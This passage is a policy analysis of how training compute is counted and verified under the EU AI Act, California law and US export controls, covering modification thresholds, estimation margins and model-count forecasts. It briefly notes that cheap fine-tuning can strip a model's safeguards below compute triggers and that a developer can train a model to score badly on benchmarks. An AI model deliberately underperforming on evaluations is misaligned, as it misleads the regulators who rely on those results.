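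This has an odd result for models just below the European threshold. A modifier who knows that the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who doesn't know this figure and can't estimate it can use only 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about one-ninetieth as much. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the limit falls from about 7 trillion tokens to about 79 billion.

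The jump at the threshold is even larger. If the base model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and has systemic risk, a modifier who doesn't know the exact figure can use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 100 times the limit for the slightly smaller model. Modifiers who don't know either model's training compute can therefore use far more compute to modify the one that the law treats as more dangerous.

| Base model's training compute | Limit if the modifier knows it | Limit if the modifier can't know or estimate it |
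|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with systemic risk | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A strict default can be useful because it gives modifiers a reason to ask for the real figure, but it puts the burden on them when the original provider has the information and no particular reason to share it. A rough estimate may not help either. Suppose the modifier knows that the base model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on between 10 trillion and 23 trillion tokens. Training it then took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range too wide for the Commission's 30% margin of error. Yet even the lowest figure gives a limit of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 40 times the default. The Commission could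 fix this by letting modifiers use the lowest plausible estimate.

### Who notifies when a modification crosses 10^25

The one-third criterion and the systemic-risk presumption don't fit together well. Suppose a company downloads a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, but the modification used only 31% of the original compute. The result depends on who did the additional training:

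| Base model | Modification | Who made it | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (31%) | Original provider | Same model, now above 10^25; the provider must notify |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (31%) | Another company | Total above 10^25, but nobody clearly has to notify |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP (35%) | Another company | The modifier becomes the provider and must notify |
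| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (5%) | Another company | The compute criterion does not make the modifier a provider |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 × 10^24 FLOP (35%) | Another company | The modifier becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify |

Article 52 places the duty to notify on the model's provider. In the second case, the modifier isn't a provider under the one-third criterion. The original provider didn't do the extra training, and the lifecycle rule covers only work done by that provider or on its behalf, so the original model remains at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Yet the modified version meets the condition in Article 51, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce the parameters that the modifier started from.

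The gap exists for base models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modification must use more than a third of the original compute to bring the total past the threshold. Within the range, the gap widens as the base model's compute approaches the threshold. For a base model of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the gap covers every modification between 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for modifications below the one-third threshold. Orrick reads them as implying that responsibility stays with the original provider, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. That exception comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The implied rule would be hard to apply because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell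 the original provider what they have done.

Orrick suggests that providers close the information gap by contract, for example by requiring customers to report modifications, allow audits and pay any resulting fines. This could work for models that a company licenses to known customers. But the developer of an open model may not know who has downloaded it, and could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models by adding such terms, because the exemptions require a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model freely.

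The modifier is the best candidate for the duty to notify because it knows how much compute it added and can test the result. The Commission could also argue that moving a model from below the threshold to above it is a significant change in systemic risk, whatever the percentage. A careful modifier would therefore notify, but the Commission would have a weak case for fining one that had relied on the FAQ. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating that anyone who takes a model past 10^25 FLOP becomes its provider. The question now has practical importance because the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

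### Modifications in instalments

A company may modify the same model many times. Suppose it starts from a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and updates it every few months, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP each time. Each update uses 7.5% of the original compute. Five updates use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 37.5% of the original compute, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether such updates should be counted together. It advises modifiers to track them continuously, because the Act uses cumulative compute and treats responsibility for a model as lasting throughout its lifecycle. Counting updates together also fits the Commission's purpose better, because five small updates can change a model as much as one large one, and a separate limit for each would be easy to avoid.

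Adding up compute is harder when several companies modify a model in turn. If each compares its own work with the model it received, three companies could each add just under a third of that model's compute without meeting the criterion. A base model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would grow to about 6.7 × 10^24, then 8.9 × 10^24, then 1.19 × 10^25. But the guidelines refer to the compute of "the original model", which could mean the first model in the chain. The limit would then be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for all three companies, and the second and third would meet the criterion, having added about 2.2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24. Under either reading, each company needs to know the model's history, but no one is required to share it.

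### California's treatment of later modifications

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, counts the compute a developer uses for later modifications, however small, towards the model's total training compute. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 therefore has a frontier model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, whether it adds the compute all at once or in ten steps.

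The law is less demanding for companies that modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to another developer's model of 9 × 10^25 would probably fall outside the law, because its own computing is below the threshold. The gap is similar to Europe's but wider, since even a modification larger than the original training run would fall outside the law if both were below 10^26.

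California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Under the bill, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A copy with less fine-tuning would have been a "covered model derivative", as would an unmodified copy or one combined with other software. Unlike the European guidelines, the bill would thus have given small modifications a legal status. But its fine-tuning rule applied only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations, so a developer could have trained a model below that threshold and then fine-tuned it past 10^26 without the rule applying.

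### The proposal for a 15% trigger

Pistillo and Villalobos propose to close this loophole without making regulators track every fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so a rule that counted all of it would cover tens of thousands of small projects. They suggest that the United States count fine-tuning compute towards a model's total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several combined.

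The proposal responded to Executive Order 14110, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model of that size costs about $100 million, so fine-tuning it beyond the trigger would cost over $15 million, which only large organisations could afford.

The 15% threshold was chosen so that fine-tuning counts only when it detectably improves a model. The calculation assumes that prediction error normally varies by about 1%, so it requires an improvement of 2%, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. Under a scaling law in which error falls with compute to the power 0.15, that improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which was rounded up to 15%. The figure is calculated from the Chinchilla results rather than measured on fine-tuned models.

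The calculation probably understates the compute required. An exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part of the error that more training can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues' full formula also includes a constant, because no model can predict text perfectly. That constant makes up most of a large model's error. According to the formula, training Chinchilla on 14.4% more data would reduce its total error by about 0.3%. A third more data would reduce it by about 0.65%, and a 2% reduction would take 2.6 times the original data. So the argument from detectable improvement doesn't support a trigger of 15% or even a third.

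A low trigger still has practical advantages. With one, a 31% modification of the base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would count towards the total. In Europe, a 15% trigger for becoming a provider would narrow the gap in the duty to notify to base models between 8.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. That trigger would also have covered training like R1-Zero's, which used an estimated fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, if another company had done it.

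### How well compute tracks a change in behaviour

R1-Zero became a very different model from its base with 20% more compute, and much less compute can sometimes change a model substantially. Pistillo and Villalobos compare the scores of three families of fine-tuned models with those of their base models. In every case fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the original compute, and it sometimes improved performance a lot, especially on narrow tasks. They also cite a method that greatly improved a language model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of the compute used for pre-training. However, they regard such cases as exceptions to the rule that fine-tuning rarely adds general abilities.

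The most worrying modifications can take little money or compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that a trigger based on the cost of a modification would miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove a model's safeguards. A trigger based on compute could miss them too. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of harmful instructions and compliant answers takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute for a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper adds that developers can avoid a threshold by stopping fine-tuning just below it or restructuring the fine-tuning to use less compute.

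A large training run can also change a model very little. A modifier could use a third of the original training compute to train a model on more text like its original data and, by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, reduce its error by well under 1%. Similarly, under the lifecycle rule, a provider that repeats a pre-training run with the same data and settings but different random starting values begins a new lifecycle, even though the new model will probably behave much like the old one.

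The one-third criterion is therefore a reasonable guide to how much data a modifier has added and whether the modifier is likely to have the resources to comply, but a poor guide to how much the model has changed. For small modifications, the Commission has to rely on its broader test of significant change, and the guidelines don't explain how to apply that test.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

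In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct test that compares the behaviour of the original and modified models. The study includes no experiments and leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

The preferred method in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* is to compare capability profiles. An evaluator tests the original and modified models on tasks of known difficulty and gives each a level in four broad domains: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, forming concepts and learning, and reasoning with numbers and logic. The evaluator then adds up the differences between the two models, counting gains and losses alike. If the total exceeds a set threshold, the modified model counts as new,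 or at least meets one condition for being new.

For example, suppose the original model is at level 4 in all four domains. One company raises its reasoning to level 6 and leaves the rest unchanged, for a total difference of 2. Another raises every domain to level 5, for a total difference of 4. An evaluator could instead use the largest difference in any one domain, which would reverse the order, with 2 for the first company's model and 1 for the second's. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the sum because it includes every domain and suits successive modifications. If two updates each raise reasoning by one level, their differences add up to the total difference of 2. If the second update reverses the first, the total difference is zero, although the compute for both still adds up.

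Their other method compares answers to individual questions, using a measure called CAPA that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The full version of the score is more informative because it also uses the probability each model gives to every option, but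 outsiders can't always obtain those probabilities.

The two methods can give opposite results. A modified model could get different questions right while staying at the same level in every domain, which would lower the CAPA score but leave the profile unchanged. It could also answer easy questions as before and improve sharply on the next level of difficulty, which would change the profile more than the overall agreement. CAPA scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and because a regulator could use the same tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

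Comparing capability profiles would miss some of the same modifications as measuring compute. Removing a model's safeguards may leave its abilities unchanged but make it far more likely to help with a crime. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a change in a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change its risk while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this to future work. CAPA could detect a change in propensities if its questions covered harmful requests, though its standard form works only with multiple-choice questions.

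Testing every modified model would also be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues consider simpler indicators such as cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and how much the parameters change. None applies equally well to every technique. Quantization needs no training data and almost no compute, but it can make a model worse. Adapters use less compute than full fine-tuning on the same amount of data. Removing knowledge from a model is much easier than adding it, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

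They therefore propose calibrating the indicators separately for each common technique. For quantization, researchers would take several models, store each at 8, 6 and 4 bits, and measure how much its capability profile changed. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, regulators could translate a threshold for behavioural change into a number of bits. The same procedure would show whether fine-tuning with a third of the original compute usually changes a model significantly, which the European Commission has so far only assumed.

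## Estimates near a threshold and how they are checked

Most mistakes in estimating training compute make no legal difference, because most models are far from any threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so Meta's count would still have exceeded the European threshold for systemic risk if it had missed two thirds of the operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, so an error of 4% could change whether it is counted as above the threshold.

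### Which errors matter

Each error in the table can put a model on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP only if the model's actual total lies within a certain range. The last column compares each error with the 30% margin that the European Commission allows.

| Source of disagreement | Effect on the estimate | Actual totals it can misclassify | Within the 30% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out attention (Llama 3.1 405B) | About 7% too low | 1.0 to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
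| Leaving out minor techniques that make up 20% of the total | 20% too low | 1.0 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Counting full recomputation of activations | A third too high | 7.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Counting operations or using chip time | Differs by a factor of 1.4 on average | 7.1 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Only if the provider reports the higher estimate |
| Combining a peak speed and a utilisation for different number formats | Twice or half the right figure | 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
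| Counting packed elements as parameters, eight to an integer (Llama 3.1 405B) | Too low by a factor of 7 | 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Using total instead of active parameters (DeepSeek-V3) | Too high by a factor of 18 | 5.5 × 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | No |

Leaving attention out of a compute estimate matters only for a model just above the threshold, unless the developer trained it mainly on very long texts. Confusing total with active parameters can lead to misclassifying almost any large mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has about 33 times as many total parameters as active ones.

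The largest errors are the easiest to find, because anyone with a model's configuration file can work out its active parameters, and a chip's data sheet lists the peak speed for each number format. Smaller errors depend on details only the developer knows, such as the lengths of the training texts.

Errors can also add up. A provider that leaves out both attention and a fifth of its total would report a figure about 25% too low. The actual total would be 34% above the reported one, which exceeds the Commission's margin, though either omission alone would fall within it.

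### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets providers use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. It expects them to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. With that margin, an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could mean that the actual compute was anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. This range includes the 10^25 FLOP threshold, as does the range for any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

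A provider with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify the Commission merely because the top of the range exceeds 10^25. The guidelines apply the threshold to the "estimated value", and a provider below it has to keep monitoring. But they also say that notification may be necessary once a provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition. If every total in the range were equally likely, the chance of exceeding 10^25 would be 31%. If the range covered the middle 95% of a bell curve, the chance would be about 23%. The Commission doesn't say whether either figure would count as "reasonably likely".

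The margin allows for error in the estimate but doesn't change the Act's threshold, which applies to the computation actually used. If the real total is 1.1 × 10^25, the model meets the condition even though 9 × 10^24 was an acceptable estimate. The extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine a provider that failed to give a required notification. A well-documented estimate would probably help the provider argue against a fine, but it wouldn't remove the duties.

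The provider's best course is to narrow the range. After ordinary pre-training, it knows the numbers of parameters and tokens and can calculate the attention operations, so the margin it needs for that stage should be well below 30%. Suppose 8.5 × 10^24 of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP comes from pre-training and is accurate to within 3%. The other 5 × 10^23 comes from synthetic data and could be wrong by a factor of two. The total is then between 8.5 × 10^24 and 9.8 × 10^24, and the provider can reasonably decide not to notify. If it can't narrow the range this far, notifying is safer.

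Providers must report two significant figures, which is more precision than the margin supports. If the reported total is 2.3 × 10^25, the actual total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. Rounding can also hide the fact that a model is over the threshold, since 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which equals the threshold but doesn't exceed it. Providers should therefore compare the unrounded figure with the threshold.

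### Estimates made before training

The provider must make its first estimate before the large pre-training run, when some inputs are still forecasts. Erben and colleagues describe how these forecasts improve. Three to twelve months before training, a developer has a rough design and an approximate parameter count. Two to six weeks before, it runs small experiments to predict how the large model will behave. In the last two weeks, it settles the configuration and commits the chips.

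They recommend notification at this last stage, when the estimate is reliable but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. Their timings vary, though. In the summary of their study, the developer becomes certain one to three weeks before pre-training, but finalises its allocation of chips three to four weeks before. They suggest that the provider send more detail after training and again when the model is final.

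Hardware failures are unlikely to change a compute forecast much. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only 1%. Changes to the training plan matter more. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so three extra days would take a run planned at 9 × 10^24 FLOP past the threshold.

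Providers must monitor both actual and expected compute so that they catch such changes. The two-week deadline for notification starts when the provider knows that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, which may be when managers approve the extra days. If the provider waited until training had passed the threshold and then took the full two weeks, the same cluster could perform another 4.8 × 10^24 operations before the provider gave notice.

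Some developers may replace separate training runs with continuous updates, leaving no single moment when they commit to a run. For these cases, Erben and colleagues would require providers to give notice when they commit to a training plan that they expect to exceed the threshold within a set period.

### Reporting both estimates

The Commission accepts an estimate from either operation counts or chip time, so a provider near the threshold can choose the method that favours it. Suppose the operation count gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and chip time gives 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference equal to the average gap between the methods. A provider that uses only the lower figure would not notify the Commission. The 30% margin around that figure extends to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the chip-time estimate.

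Erben and colleagues propose reporting both figures, which would make this choice visible. They are inconsistent about whether to average the two using the geometric or harmonic mean, but this makes little difference for most models. The harmonic mean is 1.4% lower than the geometric mean when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, 6% lower at a factor of two, and 42% lower at a factor of ten.

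Erben and colleagues' 20% rule for minor techniques has a weaker basis. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each is about 18% away from their geometric mean. They rounded this up to 20% and treated anything smaller as within the uncertainty of the estimates. But leaving out real computation always lowers the total, whereas a difference between methods can go in either direction. They also argue that precision matters little because thresholds work on a scale of tenfold steps, so mistaking 2 × 10^25 for 4 × 10^25 would have little effect. That is true at 2 × 10^25, but doubling an estimate of 6 × 10^24 would change the model's classification.

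### How a regulator could check a figure

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document training compute, training time and energy consumption, even for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Providers of qualifying open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. An open model trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have no documentation showing how close it came to the threshold. The AI Office would most want to see the documentation in such cases, and it can still ask for the information.

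It used this power on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk. This check normally requires a compute estimate, but it is unclear whether the Office asked for the estimate itself. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

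The regulator can compare the two estimates a provider reports, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This would catch only gross errors. The Commission's own Model H has a gap of about 9.7-fold, which probably reflects only extra work on the same chips. The comparison also can't expose a provider that understates both figures consistently, because the provider supplies all the inputs.

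Energy consumption offers another check. Performing 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million H100 hours. At the chip's rated power of 700 watts, they would use 4.9 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. A provider that declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP but used 10 gigawatt-hours would need to explain the difference, which could be innocent because energy figures, like chip time, include any other work the chips did.

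Cloud companies could supply evidence independent of the model's provider. For billing and maintenance, they already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A long job on tens of thousands of tightly connected chips is probably a large training run. Erben and colleagues note that such records give only an upper limit on the compute used, and that a customer could split its work between several companies. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need foreign cooperation. Some model developers own the cloud service they use, so its records wouldn't be independent evidence.

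A regulator could also estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI does this when a developer publishes too little for a direct estimate. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute and uses the curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate. It then takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen2.5 72B above the European threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when its actual total was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

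Test scores can suggest which models deserve a closer look, but they can't settle a borderline case, because a model that scores higher than expected for its declared training compute may simply have better data or a better design. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because part of their performance comes from extra computation when answering.

Undeclared training runs are even harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large computing clusters from company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. Some researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology isn't ready. For now, an employee who knows the real figure may be the most useful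 source. EU law already protects such whistleblowers, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a reporting tool for them.

### How many models exceed the threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It listed another 22 that were probably below the threshold but that it couldn't rule out. It had no compute figure for eight of the 33 and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

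Six of the 25 models with a figure were below 1.43 × 10^25, which put them within the 30% margin of the threshold. One was Inflection-2, whose developer reported 10^25. The developer said that its successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2. That is a reasonable guess for a database but a weak basis for a legal classification, since a better training method could also explain the improvement.

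Counts also depend on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI says it doesn't count releases built on the same large training run separately, which is close to the Commission's lifecycle rule. But its list includes both GPT-4o and o1, and it says o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the Commission would treat the two as one model.

The list is now too old to show how many models exceed the threshold, and forecasts vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP.

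Kumar and Manning started from the total computation available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90% of all training compute. The share that goes to the largest model strongly affects the forecast, because the more it uses, the less is left for others of similar size. They let this share vary between 5% and 50%.

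Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and predicts about 30 models above the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Steady percentage growth between those dates would give roughly 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts draw on the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

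That database covers only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. In May 2025, at least 324 known models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. The omission matters less near the frontier today, but it will matter more for the 10^25 FLOP threshold as the frontier moves further above it. Models also enter the database some time after training, and it never includes those that a company keeps to itself.

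None of these figures is a count of the models the European rules cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never reach the EU market and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify existing models could add to the total. The forecast by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for planning an inspection service.

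### The case for raising the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The regulator's limited staff supports their case. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list, but each person would have nearly five models if Kumar and Manning's median estimate for 2028 is correct.

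Raising the threshold once would not help for long. Only two of the 25 models with figures on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, but Epoch AI forecasts about 30 by the start of 2027, which is more than Erben and colleagues want to cover. A tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about a year and a half of growth in training compute, so Erben and colleagues also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year.

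Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a given capability takes less compute each year. Erben and colleagues accept this but would prefer the Commission to use its power to designate capable smaller models. Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would bring in many old models along with the few new ones that matter. Their solution is sensible if the Commission actually uses that power.

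Regulators could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold would keep rising. A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload fairly stable, but providers would find it hard to plan. Before February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised it about ninefold.

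The relative threshold would also depend on one company's figure, and the figure for Grok-3 is an outside estimate. If that estimate were twice the true value, the threshold for every other developer would also be twice as high as it should be. Erben and colleagues add that companies might time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. Basing the threshold on the general trend in large training runs would reduce both problems.

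### Adding other tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts the state's governor convened, describes training compute as the most attractive cost-based threshold, but best combined with other measures for most purposes. Adding a capability test to a compute test reduces the number of models a law covers if a model must meet both, and increases it if meeting either is enough. Europe's power to designate models works in the second way.

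The alternatives have their own measurement problems. Erben and colleagues examine a threshold based on training cost and cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. But the price of computation falls each year, and a regulator would have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but they can't be run until the model exists, the results depend on how the tester words the questions, and a developer can deliberately train a model to score badly.

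Benchmarks would be most useful when a compute estimate leaves a model's classification in doubt. A provider with an estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could submit test results after training, and the regulator could rely on those instead of disputing a few per cent of the operations.

### What the Commission has done

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported on an internal note in which the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year. The Commission gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This is awkward because a higher threshold would make the Commission rely more on other criteria to find risky models.

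Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The AI Office was still reviewing the state of the technology in November. On 16 November, it briefed the Act's advisory forum on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by early December 2026.

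### How counting rules move the threshold

By revising how training compute is counted, the Commission can change which models are covered without changing the threshold. If a new counting rule reduced every model's total by 20%, a model would need 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP under the old rule to reach 10^25 under the new one, which would have the same effect as raising the threshold by 25%.

Most counting rules affect some models more than others. The hypothetical project with private synthetic data totaled 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's guidelines and 8.5 × 10^24 under the rules that Erben and colleagues propose. For that project, adopting their rules would be equivalent to raising the threshold to 1.24 × 10^25, while counting the teacher's training would be equivalent to lowering it to 2.6 × 10^24. Neither change would affect a developer that used no synthetic data and no teacher.

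This also affects the published counts of models, because most outside estimates cover little more than pre-training. If the other compute that the Commission counts adds 20% to the pre-training total, every model with a pre-training total above 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold, including some that outsiders list as below it.

To change the threshold, the European Commission has to adopt a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission can amend its guidelines on its own, however, and it warns that their list of excluded computation may change as technology evolves. A new exclusion could therefore take a model out of the systemic-risk category without the scrutiny that a higher threshold would receive.

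## How export controls measure computing performance

The United States has restricted exports of fast computers for decades, partly because foreign militaries could use them to design weapons. Officials therefore had to measure computing speed long before anyone proposed counting the operations in a training run. Since 1991 they have used three main formulas, which differ most in how they treat operations on numbers with fewer bits. The table shows how much one operation counts relative to a 64-bit operation under each formula. It also includes the European Commission's rule for training compute.

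| Length of the numbers | Composite Theoretical Performance, 1991–2006 | Adjusted Peak Performance, since 2006 | Total Processing Performance, since 2023 | Commission's rule for training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

### Composite Theoretical Performance

An earlier measure, the processing data rate, estimated how many bits a computer could process per second. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989) showed that, under the rules for exports to China, an exporter could get a licence for a computer with 16 processors but not for a less powerful one with two of the same processors. Each processor had a rate of 88 million bits per second. In the 16-processor computer, each processor had its own memory,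 so the rules treated them as 16 separate machines, each slow enough to qualify for a licence. In the other computer, the two processors shared a larger memory, so the rules counted one in full and the other at 75%. This gave a total of 154 million bits per second, which was too fast for a machine with that much memory.

Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) replaced this measure in August 1991. Its unit was the MTOPS, a million theoretical operations per second. The score of a single processor was

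R × (1/3 + WL/96)

where R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and WL is the word length, meaning the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A processor that performed 300 million operations per second scored 300 MTOPS at 64 bits and 200 at 32 bits. If it could use several word lengths, the one with the highest score counted. For processors that shared memory, the fastest counted in full and the rest at 75%. Processors without shared memory counted for less, depending on how many there were and how fast their connections were.

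The word-length factor became a problem when ordinary processors gained instructions for sound and video. A processor with these instructions might perform four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation. Each 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one, so using the short format doubled the processor's score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledged that short operations could overstate a machine's capability for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two. The Bureau, which administers these controls within the US Commerce Department, had more reason to worry about vector supercomputers. These machines apply one instruction to many numbers and were especially good at military simulations, but CTP underrated them compared with clusters of ordinary processors.

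CTP was also hard to calculate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts struggled to agree on the result.

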